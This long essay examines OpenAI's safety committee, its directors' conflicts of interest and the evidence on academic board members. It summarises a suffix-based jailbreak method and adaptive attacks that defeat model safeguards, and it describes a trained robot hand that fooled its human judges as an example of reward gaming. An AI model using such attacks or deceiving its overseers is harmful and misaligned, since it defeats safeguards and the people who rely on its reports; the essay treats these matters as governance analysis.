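The bottom row contains the best reply to the case against board seats. METR and Transluce can find a danger and, within limits, tell the public about it, but of the three, only the SSC can make a company wait. Someone who gave up a seat there because outside oversight is better in principle would lose that power, and Congress hasn't created an equivalent one for outside overseers.

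Governments have some power in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. California has asked a court to change OpenAI's practices. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act is due to let the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release.

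The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill tomorrow, the automation of AI research that Christiano fears could arrive before most of the bill took effect. In that case, company boards would be making many of the decisions.

Board members and outside assessors can also make up for each other's weaknesses, since the SSC has legal authority but, as far as outsiders know, no dedicated staff, and the assessors have staff but no authority. Under Transluce's agreement, the SSC will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Kolter and Christiano could therefore learn things about OpenAI's tests that the company's managers hadn't thought to tell them, and use those findings to argue for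 a delay.

The assessors could also make it harder for the committee to ignore problems. The SSC will have their full report, so if OpenAI later releases a model with a flaw described in it, directors will find it difficult to claim that nobody warned them. California's lawyers would also have a specific document to ask for.

How well this works depends on what the committee does with the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on actual decisions. If Kolter and Christiano could win a majority, the SSC could give the assessments that influence by refusing to consent to a release until the assessors had seen what they asked for.

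## Are professors independent of the companies they oversee?

The SSC can make OpenAI wait only if enough of its members are willing to refuse people they work with. Professors seem well placed to do that, because a university pays their salaries and the company can't end their careers. Whether Kolter counts as independent depends on the test used, because OpenAI has also paid him a director's fee and uses the services of a security company he co-founded.

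### What "independent" can mean

The loosest standard of independence requires only that a director not work for the company. All eleven Foundation directors except Altman meet it. A stricter standard also excludes anyone with a financial tie large enough to matter. Some judges also consider personal and professional ties, such as an old friendship with the chief executive or a job at a university that hopes for donations from the company.

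In ordinary speech, people who call a director independent often mean that the director will object when it matters, which no disclosure form can show. A director with several ties to the company may object more than one with none. Helen Toner's colleagues learned more about her willingness to dissent from her dispute with Altman over a paper she had co-written than they would have from a list of her investments.

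*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, defines a person as having a conflict of interest if they must exercise judgment on another's behalf and have some interest that tends to make that judgment less reliable. They can have a conflict without acting on the interest. By this definition, an academic who also holds a post at a private company always has a conflict, however honest they are.

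### The formal tests

Paragraph 15 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a majority of OpenAI's company board to be independent. These directors can't be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment". Because of the word "could", a tie may disqualify a director even if it has never influenced a vote. But the company board itself decides who meets the standard, and the memorandum sets no monetary thresholds or time limits to guide it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say which directors it considers independent and how it decides.

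Paragraph 15 doesn't apply to Kolter or Christiano, because neither is a director of the company. The MOU also doesn't forbid the SSC's chair from doing business with the company. OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy presumably covers such dealings, but OpenAI hasn't published the details.

Stock exchanges set firmer limits. Their rules don't bind OpenAI because it isn't listed yet, but they would apply to the company's board after a share offering.

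| Test | Who decides | What rules a director out |
|---|---|---|
| MOU, paragraph 15 | The company board | Being an employee or manager, or having any tie that could compromise judgment |
| New York Stock Exchange | The listed company's board, within fixed limits | Employment at the company in the past three years; more than $120,000 from it in a year, besides director's fees; working for a business whose trade with it exceeds $1 million or 2 per cent of that business's revenue, whichever is more |
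| Nasdaq | The listed company's board, within fixed limits | Similar limits on employment and pay; being an executive, partner or controlling shareholder of an organisation whose trade with the company exceeds $200,000 or 5 per cent of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more |
| Delaware case law | A judge, usually after someone sues | Any tie, financial or personal, strong enough to sway the director on the decision in dispute |

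Both exchanges also expect the board to look for other ties that might matter. Still, one person can pass one exchange's fixed limits and fail the other's. Suppose Kolter sat on the board of a listed OpenAI, and his security company, Gray Swan, earned $10 million in a year, including $600,000 from OpenAI. (Both figures are invented.) The New York limit would be $1 million, so he would be within it. Nasdaq's limit would be $500,000, so he would fail if his post at Gray Swan made him an executive officer.

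The limits are generous to directors who run large companies. BNY, the bank that Robin Vince runs, had revenue of more than $18 billion in 2024, so under the New York rule it could pay OpenAI over $360 million a year before Vince automatically stopped counting as independent.

The exchanges designed these rules to protect shareholders, so they mainly cover a director's independence from management. The New York exchange says that owning even a significant amount of the company's stock doesn't by itself make a director dependent. That makes sense for a director whose job is to look after other stockholders, but much less for a member of a safety committee, who may have to approve something that hurts the share price. So a director could pass every exchange test and still have the wrong incentives for the SSC.

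Tax law has another definition of independence, which allows directors to receive reasonable pay for serving on the board. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit reported that eight of its nine voting directors were independent. The ninth was presumably Altman, as chief executive. If so, OpenAI counted Kolter as independent, along with Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo, who both run companies that use OpenAI's models.

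### The two Stanford professors at Oracle

Delaware judges have considered whether tenured professors are independent, in a case about the software company Oracle. Shareholders accused four of its leaders, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling shares on inside information. Oracle formed a committee to decide whether the lawsuit should continue. Its members were two new directors from Stanford, the computer scientist Hector Garcia-Molina and the law professor Joseph Grundfest. They produced a report of more than 1,100 pages and recommended ending the case.

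In 2003 the judge, Leo Strine, refused to end the lawsuit. One of the accused, Michael Boskin, was another Stanford professor and had once taught Grundfest. A second, Donald Lucas, was a Stanford graduate and donor. Ellison had given money to the university and had discussed giving much more. Strine accepted that neither committee member depended on these men for a living, and both members had offered to give up their committee pay. But he doubted that they could easily accuse a colleague and two of their university's donors of serious wrongdoing.

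Strine found that the committee hadn't proved its own independence, as a committee must when it asks a court to end shareholders' claims. He didn't find that the professors had acted in bad faith, and he later ruled for the defendants on the evidence, much as the committee had recommended.

Whether a court finds a director independent can depend on who has to prove it. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a case about Martha Stewart's media company, the Delaware Supreme Court presumed that the directors were independent and required the shareholder to show otherwise. It held that being friends with Stewart and moving in the same social circle weren't enough to rebut that presumption.

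A 2025 amendment to Delaware law gave the exchanges' rules more weight. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence standard, courts now presume that the director is disinterested in deals to which they aren't a party. A challenger needs substantial and specific facts to overcome the presumption. After a share offering, OpenAI's judgment about its company directors' independence would therefore be harder to dispute.

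Delaware's judges assess independence for the particular decision in dispute, so Kolter might be independent for one vote and not for another. His business gives him no obvious stake in how OpenAI stores its model weights, but he would have a clear stake if the SSC were deciding whether tests his own company ran were good enough. Judging by the Oracle case, a large gift from OpenAI to his department at Carnegie Mellon could also matter, even if none of it reached him.

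### What tenure protects

A tenured professor who loses a board seat still has a secure job, so it is easier for a professor to vote against the chief executive or resign than for a director who lives on board fees or whose own business relies on the company. A professor's standing also depends largely on the opinion of other researchers, which higher revenue at OpenAI wouldn't improve.

Research on ordinary companies offers some support for this. *Corporate Law Professors on Public Company Boards*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the law professor Lawrence Cunningham, describes a 2015 study which found that academic directors had stronger ethical reputations than other directors and fewer direct connections to insiders. It also found that they faced conflicts between the interests of their companies and their universities. When Cunningham wrote, nearly one in eight directors of American public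 companies was a professor.

Professors have very different jobs, though. Cunningham also cites a study of more than 400 public companies that added academics to their boards over twelve years. About 60 per cent of those academics were university administrators, whose work often includes raising money. Kolter is partly an administrator too. *Zico Kolter*, Datadog's biography of him for a technology conference, still listed him as a department head after he became chair of the SSC.

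Tenure guarantees a professor's salary, but a machine-learning laboratory also needs grants to pay doctoral students and computing power that few universities can afford. Its researchers may want access to a company's unreleased models, and its graduates will be looking for jobs at places like OpenAI. These needs can make a professor reluctant to oppose a company even without a threat or a bargain. A department head who helps students towards careers in AI may find it uncomfortable to become known as the person who delays the industry's products.

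Reputation is also a weaker safeguard at the SSC than in most academic work. Other researchers can point out mistakes in a paper Kolter publishes, but they can't check his vote on a model, because it is confidential.

### What OpenAI paid its directors

Kolter joined the board on 8 August 2024 and received $53,494 for the rest of the year, according to the nonprofit's tax return. That is equivalent to about $134,000 a year. Taylor, D'Angelo and Sue Desmond-Hellmann received $140,000 each. Lawrence Summers, the other professor on the board at the time, received $143,702, the most of any outside director.

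OpenAI estimated that each outside director worked five hours a week, which makes Kolter's fee roughly $500 an hour. Annualized, the fee exceeds the exchanges' $120,000 limit, but director's fees don't count towards that limit. The fee is also small compared with the more than $600,000 that Alphabet paid its chair, John Hennessy, in 2025.

The source of the money is more awkward than the amount. The nonprofit paid its outside directors nothing, and all their fees came from other parts of OpenAI, listed on the return as "related organizations". So the people meant to hold the business to its mission were paid by the wider group they were overseeing. These figures predate the restructuring, and the arrangement may have changed. If it hasn't, the Foundation now has ample money to pay Kolter and Christiano itself.

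The return reports no deferred or other pay for the outside directors. It doesn't list their shareholdings, so it doesn't show whether Kolter owns any part of OpenAI.

### Kolter's company and its work for OpenAI

Kolter's role at Gray Swan complicates his independence more than the fee does. He founded the company with colleagues from Carnegie Mellon. It sells tests designed to make AI systems misbehave and software that blocks such behaviour. When he joined the board, OpenAI disclosed that he was Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. By May 2026 he was its chief scientist, and Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists him among its leaders.

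Gray Swan began by testing models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to AI Summit NY's conference listing, *Gray Swan AI*. In October 2024, less than three months after Kolter joined OpenAI's board, Gray Swan promoted an article on its *Latest News* page about its work protecting AI models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Gray Swan was still using the relationship as a selling point in 2026. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company announced that it had raised $40 million from investors and said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. It also said that eleven recent system cards, the reports developers publish about their models' abilities and risks, cite its work. According to the announcement, developers use its benchmarks in their safety evaluations before releasing their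 most advanced models.

The SSC exists partly to judge such evaluations. If Gray Swan tested a model and the committee reviewed the results, Kolter would be assessing the work of a company he co-founded and presumably holds shares in. He might trust the results too readily because he knows the people and methods, or he might notice what the tests had missed sooner than anyone else.

His financial interest in Gray Swan could push him either way. Gray Swan could lose a valuable customer if he angered OpenAI, which gives him a reason to approve releases. But he also has a reason to delay them, because demanding more testing as chair would increase demand for what Gray Swan sells. The company also works for Anthropic and Meta, so he has commercial relationships with OpenAI's competitors while he receives confidential papers about OpenAI's plans. In the fundraising announcement, he said Gray Swan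 wanted to ensure that AI "deployments can continue without sacrificing reliability and security". That is a sensible aim, but it also serves his financial interest, because Gray Swan's business grows when companies deploy more AI.

Neither company has published what OpenAI pays Gray Swan, and the size of Kolter's stake isn't public. OpenAI also hasn't said whether he steps aside when the SSC considers Gray Swan's work. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether his ties to Gray Swan create a serious conflict of interest.

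Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded Gray Swan with Kolter, gave up his stake over a similar conflict. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose political arm sponsored a California AI safety bill in 2024. After critics pointed out that the bill could bring business to Gray Swan, he announced that he would divest. Kolter's conflict is arguably more direct, since he has a vote on whether a particular customer may release a particular product.

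Kolter has also worked for the German engineering group Bosch. His biography at Datadog gives his title there as "Chief Expert". Bosch isn't an AI developer like OpenAI, so the main question about the job is how much of his time it takes.

Carnegie Mellon has some say over Kolter's outside roles. American research universities commonly allow full-time professors about a day a week for outside work, and those that receive federal grants must have researchers disclose financial interests that could affect their studies. Five hours a week for OpenAI would fit within the one-day limit, but his hours at Gray Swan and Bosch aren't public. Such rules protect a university's teaching and research. Carnegie Mellon may reasonably ask whether OpenAI distracts Kolter from his students, but it isn't responsible for whether he judges OpenAI's models fairly. It also publicised his appointment and gains some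 prestige from having a professor on such a prominent board.

### The other directors' business ties

Most of Kolter's colleagues also have commercial ties. *Not For Private Gain* lists six directors with links to OpenAI or its market, and *OpenAI Report Card* adds details from documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

| Director | Reported tie | How it connects to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Stakes in the fusion company Helion (about $1.7 billion), the chip maker Cerebras and others | OpenAI has a $20 billion contract with Cerebras and has discussed buying power from Helion |
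| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora; stake in Cerebras | Quora's chatbot service Poe is a major customer; Cerebras is a supplier |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Customer |
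| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Customer |
| Zico Kolter | Co-founder and chief scientist of Gray Swan | Supplier of safety tests |

The table includes Kolter because of Gray Swan's own publications. Not For Private Gain doesn't count him among the six, and treats him as the only director who was clearly separate from the company before Christiano arrived. But if running one of OpenAI's customers is a commercial tie, so is co-founding one of its suppliers, as Kolter did with Gray Swan. By that standard, seven of the eleven Foundation directors have a commercial tie.

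If every tie in the table disqualified a director under paragraph 15, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone would count as independent among the company's nine directors, two short of a majority. OpenAI would presumably answer that a bank's subscription to its software doesn't compromise the judgment of the bank's chief executive. That is plausible for Vince and Vélez, whose companies could switch to another model fairly easily. It is less convincing for Taylor, because Sierra's products depend on models like OpenAI's.

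The exchanges' fixed limits can miss financial interests like D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras. OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after it signed the MOU. Unless D'Angelo controls Cerebras or works there, the contract wouldn't automatically disqualify him as independent under either exchange's rules. A Delaware judge could still consider how much he stood to gain from it.

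The usual remedy is recusal, in which the director discloses the interest and stays out of the decision. Local News Matters (2026) covered testimony by Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, about a proposal for OpenAI to buy a large amount of energy from Helion. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both had a financial interest in Helion. Both men told the board and didn't vote. Zilis was still uneasy about what she called a "major bet on a speculative technology". Her unease shows the limit of recusal, because the remaining directors voted knowing that their chief executive had a stake in Helion.

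Recusal also works better for a single contract than for a continuing relationship. If Kolter stepped aside whenever Gray Swan's tests were part of the evidence, the SSC would lose its chair in the discussions he knows most about. Christiano could partly fill in for him, but would then be the only AI safety specialist taking part.

### Christiano's two public roles

Christiano's conflict comes from his government post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests OpenAI's models among others. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and CAISI's experts looked for ways to attack it. Without some separation between the two roles, Christiano could have helped to test a company he also oversaw.

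The OpenAI Foundation announced that he is recused there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. A federal criminal law bars government employees from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director, so if he is a government employee, he is probably legally required to stay out of OpenAI matters. Recusal from all model evaluations makes sense because CAISI also tests the models of OpenAI's competitors, and how harshly it judges them could help or hurt OpenAI.

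This conflict is easier to manage than Kolter's, because Christiano steps back from the government's work and can take full part in the SSC's. But the arrangement hurts the public, because evaluating advanced models was one of the main things Christiano did for the government, and CAISI has lost some of his expertise to OpenAI's board.

Recusing himself also wouldn't make him forget what he learned about other developers' models. He may owe the government confidentiality about weaknesses in a competitor's safeguards, but knowing about them could still affect how he judges OpenAI's. This may help the SSC, since he has a better idea than most directors of what good safeguards look like.

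He left his job at OpenAI in 2021, more than three years before he joined the board, so it wouldn't count against him under the exchanges' rules. But the strict definition of a conflict has no time limit, and he may still care about his former colleagues.

### What medicine and AI research show

Researchers have studied professors on company boards for much longer in medicine than in AI. In a 2014 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, University of Pittsburgh researchers looked for academic leaders on the boards of 47 large drug companies. ProPublica reported that 19 of the companies (40 per cent) had at least one director who also held a leadership post at an American academic medical centre in 2012, including 16 of the 17 companies based in the United States.

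The researchers counted 41 such people. Six were drug company executives who served on hospital boards. The rest earned an average of $312,564 that year as company directors, more than twice Kolter's annual rate, according to figures from UPMC (2014), the medical centre connected with the university. Unlike Kolter, they also owed a duty to the drug companies' shareholders, which was the researchers' main concern.

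Ties between academia and industry are still common. *Changes in U.S. medical school conflict of interest policies* found that 20 of 120 deans at 30 medical schools took money from industry in 2023. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a review of earlier research, describes a study that found that 180 American healthcare companies had directors from 85 nonprofit academic institutions. Those institutions included 19 of the 20 medical schools with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health.

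These studies count relationships, so they don't show that a dean changed a clinical trial to please a company, or that a company behaved better because a dean sat on its board. They are mostly useful to OpenAI as a warning that an academic title is a poor guide to whether someone has industry money.

A large majority of the computer scientists studied at four leading universities had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one, according to Abdalla and Abdalla's 2020 study, *The Grey Hoodie Project*. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites this finding and criticises an article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. The five included a vice-president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms.

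Industry funding may shape a field even when it is disclosed. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) used funding statements and authors' affiliations to compare papers funded by large technology companies with publicly funded and unfunded ones. The company-funded papers were cited more and were more insular in what they cited. That doesn't make their results wrong, but a professor who wants to be influential in AI research has a reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

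Ordinary disclosure rules miss some ties between professors and companies. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), most scientists know they should report payments and shares, but they vary in whether they declare past funding, special access to data or collaboration with a company. The paper recommends that journals enforce disclosure more strictly, but it doesn't call for academics to cut all ties with industry.

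If nearly every qualified person has some connection, excluding all of them would leave the SSC without specialists. *A Framework for Assessing the Permissibility of Academic Leaders’ Outside Activities* (McCoy, Gaines and colleagues, 2025), a paper by medical ethicists, offers a more practical approach. It proposes questions for universities to ask before they let a dean or department head join an outside board. Is the organisation's work closely related to the university's? If so, is the role likely to bring substantial benefits to the university or society? Could someone get the same benefits with less conflict? Can the university manage the remaining risks without undue burden?

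They apply these questions to unpaid roles too, because an unpaid director still owes a duty to the other organisation and gives it time. They also consider the burden of recusal. When the chief executive of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute joined the board of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, the institute barred her from overseeing or discussing ten clinical trials and fourteen agreements with that company, so other people had to take over that part of her job.

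Kolter's SSC seat is reasonably defensible on these questions. OpenAI's work is very close to his department's, which creates a real risk of a conflict of interest, but the possible benefit to the public is unusually large. A purely advisory role would create less conflict but would not come with the power to halt a release. The university could choose someone who doesn't head a department. That person would have less influence over the university's dealings with OpenAI, but perhaps also less standing with the other directors.

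Kolter's stake in Gray Swan is harder to justify on the same questions, because the public doesn't need the SSC's chair to own part of a company that tests OpenAI's models. He could sell the stake, or OpenAI could hire another firm to do the tests. Either would be much less disruptive than replacing him as chair.

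## Does academic expertise improve a board's oversight?

If Kolter left the SSC over his ties to Gray Swan, the committee would lose one of its two AI safety specialists. It is hard to measure directly how much worse its oversight would be, because too few AI companies have such a committee for a comparison. But the specialists' published research shows what they are equipped to judge, and economists have studied thousands of ordinary companies, many with professors on their boards.

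### The knowledge a safety committee needs

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once its own staff use them, and guards against large-scale misuse after release. Overseeing all of that takes more kinds of knowledge than any one director has.

| Knowledge | A question it helps to answer | Who has it on the Foundation board |
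|---|---|---|
| How models fail and how to test them | Do these results show that the model is safe? | Kolter and Christiano |
| Security operations | Would we notice an intruder, or an AI agent that had escaped its test environment? | Nakasone |
| Public policy | What should we tell governments, and when? | Christiano and Nakasone, from government service |
| Nonprofit law | Does this decision serve the mission, and can we prove it? | Seligman is a lawyer, but made her name in litigation and at Sony |
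| Finance | Is the safety budget big enough, and what would a delay really cost? | Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince, none of them known to sit on the SSC |

Someone who knows how to attack a model doesn't necessarily know how to run a secure network. OpenAI recruited Nakasone for the operational side, to help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board* (2024). The Hugging Face hack shows why a committee needs both skills. It began in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

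When OpenAI (2024) formed the committee that May, none of its directors was a safety researcher.

The committee's job has become more technical since then. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. An aviation regulator can check an argument against decades of crash investigations. The SSC has little comparable evidence, so it relies heavily on its members' own ability to spot a bad argument.

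### What Kolter's research equips him to judge

Kolter has worked on both defending and attacking AI models. In 2019 he, Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld published a way to guarantee that small changes to a picture won't alter an image classifier's answer. The classifier looks at many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and gives the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the result, where

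R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R is larger when the winner is clearer, and also when there is more noise, provided the classifier can still recognise the picture. The method guaranteed the right answer against very small changes for 49 per cent of a standard collection of photographs. That was a good result at the time, and it shows how hard a real guarantee is to get. Today's large language models have no comparable guarantee.

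In the 2023 attack on chatbots' safeguards, he, Andy Zou and colleagues added a string of characters to the end of requests that a model would refuse. A program estimated which changes to the string would make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing, tried a batch of them, kept the best and repeated the process. The team ran this search on small open models, whose workings they could inspect, but the resulting strings also worked on closed commercial chatbots. They succeeded in more than four-fifths of tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, though in only about 2 per cent on Anthropic's Claude 2.

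This work prepares Kolter to judge whether safeguards would withstand someone determined to bypass them. It is less useful for judging whether a model has developed goals of its own, and it has little to do with running a security team or deciding how much money safety research needs.

### What Christiano's research adds

Christiano has spent much of his career on the possibility that an AI system only appears to behave well. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained software by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which they preferred. The method worked well, but one simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, so the human judges thought it had grasped it.

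Four years later Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a harder version of the problem. They imagined an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. If a thief took the diamond and propped a photograph of it in front of the camera, the system might have information showing that the diamond was gone while the diamond's owners saw nothing wrong. The three looked for a training method that would make the system report such information, but for every method they came up with, they could think of a case where it would fail.

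He also has experience evaluating AI models. A team at his Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 and later became METR. The OpenAI Foundation says he worked in government on evaluating models for abilities that affect national security. So he is well placed to ask whether a model behaved well in a test because it is safe or because good behaviour earned a high score.

He can't settle that question with a standard test, because researchers don't have a reliable one. He would also be judging training methods derived from one he helped develop, although he has been frank about the dangers of rewarding AI agents for results. Like Kolter, he has never managed a company nearly as large as OpenAI.

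### What left with Toner

Toner's publications at Georgetown deal with institutions more than with models. In 2021 she and Zachary Arnold wrote about AI accidents and recommended that governments and companies share information about them. In 2023 she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels borrowed the idea of "costly signals" from international relations. They argued that a government's or company's promise is easier to believe if breaking it would harm whoever made it. By that standard, OpenAI's agreement with California deserves more trust than a promise on its blog, because the state can go to court to enforce it.

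A director with this background can ask whether staff have to report incidents to the board, and whether a safety policy binds the company or only describes its current intentions. Both questions mattered a great deal in 2026. Toner also co-wrote introductions to technical safety research, so she knew the concepts. But she didn't build or attack models, and might have needed help to judge a test.

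### One question about one evaluation

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy therefore required stronger safeguards, and the safety of a release depended heavily on whether they worked.

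Suppose the company tells the SSC that its safeguards blocked 1,990 of the 2,000 known attacks it tried, or 99.5 per cent. A director with a business background might ask whether that met the target and whether an outside firm had repeated the test. Those are sensible questions, and the answer to both could be yes.

Kolter could ask something else: did the attackers know how the safeguards worked, and could they keep changing their attacks until one got through?

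If the testers only ran through a list of known attacks, they learned only that the safeguards stop those attacks, whereas real attackers adapt. Even an attacker who tries variations at random, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, has about a 92 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 500 attempts. Attempts aren't really independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than chance. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models against attacks that adapted to them. Most of the defences had originally let almost no attacks through, but in these tests most failed more than 90 per cent of the time.

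The answer would raise further questions, such as how many hours the testers spent, whether OpenAI would notice a customer making 500 attempts, and how quickly it would close the account. The last two are in Nakasone's field.

Any director could read this example and ask the same question next time, so a technical director's advantage lies mostly in judging the answer. Two weeks of red-teaming sounds reassuring to a director who doesn't know how much more a good team can do in three.

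### Professors on the boards of ordinary companies

The most favourable evidence comes from Francis, Hasan and Wu (2015), in *Professors in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Corporate Governance*. They studied the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1998 to 2011. Their 2014 working paper found academics on the boards of around 40 per cent of these companies.

According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies with academic directors had a 3.5 per cent higher Tobin's Q (roughly, market value divided by book value) and a 3 per cent higher return on assets. If a company without an academic director were worth twice its book value, a similar company with one would be worth about 2.07 times, which is a modest difference but not a trivial one for a large company.

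The results on monitoring are more relevant to a safety committee. Companies with academic directors had lower discretionary accruals, accounting adjustments managers can use to make profits look better. They paid their chief executives less, and poor performance was more strongly linked to a chief executive's dismissal. They also made better acquisitions and produced more patents.

Other researchers have found no benefit. *Professors on the Board* (Cho, Jung and colleagues, 2017) cites two such studies. In a 2005 study by Eliezer Fich, investors responded when companies appointed other companies' chief executives as directors, but did not respond significantly when they appointed professors. Ran Duchin and colleagues found in 2010 that academic directors made no difference to financial performance.

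### Which professors

Results also depend on the professor's field. White, Woidtke and colleagues (2014), in *Appointments of academic directors*, measured how share prices moved when companies announced a new academic director. Investors welcomed professors of science, medicine and engineering, whom companies seemed to choose for their expertise, but reacted little to business professors. Yet Francis and colleagues found that business professors had the most positive effect on performance. Both results can be right, because investors' expectations on the day of an announcement can differ from a company's performance over years.

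Cho and colleagues studied outcomes closer to public benefit, using ratings of companies' charitable giving, treatment of employees and commitment to diversity across 10,297 company-years between 2003 and 2011. Companies had better ratings if their boards included professors of science, engineering or medicine, but professors of business, economics or law made no significant difference.

The agency scored each company's strengths, such as generous donations, separately from its weaknesses. Companies with professors on their boards had more strengths, but not significantly fewer weaknesses. This makes the result less encouraging for Kolter than it seems, because a safety committee exists to prevent harm, and a company can give more to charity without doing less damage.

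*The Value of Academic Directors to Stakeholders* studied companies in Taiwan, where the law lists university teaching among the qualifications for an independent director. Academics held 40 per cent of the independent seats in its sample. Companies with academic directors were more likely to publish a voluntary report on their social responsibility and to have an outsider verify it. Professors' knowledge of the company's industry made a difference, but their accounting expertise had little effect.

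In several of the studies, university administrators were less useful. Professors without administrative posts accounted for the better performance that Francis and colleagues found, and the link with social ratings was weaker for presidents, deans and heads of department. *Impact of professor-directors on Chinese firms' environmental performance* (Chen, Fan and Song, 2023) found that Chinese companies with professors on the board did more voluntary environmental work between 2010 and 2017, but the effect turned negative when all the professors held administrative titles.

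Kolter was a department head when he joined OpenAI's board, so this finding appears to apply to him, but the likely reasons for it apply less well. Cho and colleagues suspected that administrators were too busy, and found that they held more seats on other companies' boards. The explanation proposed in the Chinese environmental study was that administrators might share local governments' preference for economic growth. A department head at Carnegie Mellon could be too busy, but is very unlikely to share that preference.

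### Why companies with professors may already be different

These comparisons would not be conclusive even if they all agreed, because companies don't choose directors at random. In Cho and colleagues' sample, companies with professors on the board were larger and older (31 years on average, against 25), and had more women on the board and steadier share prices. Suppose a drug company's laboratory makes a breakthrough and the company then invites a chemist onto its board. Its profits and patents will probably rise over the next few years, but the chemist may have contributed nothing to the increase.

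Professors also choose which boards to serve on, and one with a reputation to protect may turn down a badly run company or leave when trouble starts. Either choice would make companies with professors on their boards look better than companies without them.

Researchers usually start by adjusting for measurable differences between companies, such as size, age and industry. They can't adjust this way for differences they can't measure, such as whether a chief executive welcomes criticism. A chief executive who does might both appoint a professor and run an honest company.

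White and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing each company's share price before and after it appointed a professor to its board. But a company may appoint a scientist because it is moving into a promising new field, and investors may be responding to the move.

Cho and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a company has professors on its board but shouldn't affect its social ratings in any other way. They chose the share of a company's other directors who also sat with professors on different boards, reasoning that directors who know professors are more likely to recruit them. The link with ratings remained, but the instrument looks weak. Its t-statistic in predicting the share of professors was 2.87, which corresponds to an F-statistic of about 8, below the economists' traditional minimum of 10. Well-connected directors might also sit on the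 boards of companies that care more about their public image, which would undermine the method.

Ratings tended to fall after a company lost its last professor, but didn't clearly rise when a company added one. If professors caused the better ratings, one would expect both.

*The Supply of Corporate Directors and Board Independence* (Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Masulis, 2013) found that companies near a large pool of potential directors had more independent boards. It used location as an instrument to estimate the effect of independence, and found that independence raised companies' value. But the paper studied independence in general rather than academic expertise. Location also didn't matter for the largest quarter of companies, so the result may not apply to OpenAI, which can recruit directors from anywhere.

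### When China made professors leave

A better test would use cases in which professors left boards for reasons unrelated to the companies. China came close to providing such a test on 3 November 2015, when its Ministry of Education issued a rule against university employees serving as directors of listed companies. The rule was part of an anti-corruption campaign and was aimed mainly at senior university officials, but many companies read it more broadly. Over the next six months, 330 academics resigned from boards. *The value of academics*, a 2019 study by Chen, Garel and Tourani-Rad, used those resignations to estimate what the professors had been worth.

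The researchers calculated abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return and the return predicted by a statistical model. Over the three days around the announcement, companies with academic directors had an abnormal return of −1.72 per cent. The average for all listed companies was −1.70 per cent, so companies with no professors to lose did almost as badly. The difference between the two groups was 0.21 percentage points, or 0.46 when the researchers compared companies that were similar in size, industry, performance and other respects. The fair estimate of the rule's immediate effect is one of these two small differences.

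Share prices fell by about 0.77 per cent relative to expectations on the day a professor's resignation became public, compared with 0.10 per cent for independent directors' resignations in general. Losing a professor may have hurt companies more than it usually would because the rule made it hard to find another. Companies replaced 22 per cent of departing academics with other academics before the rule and 8 per cent after it.

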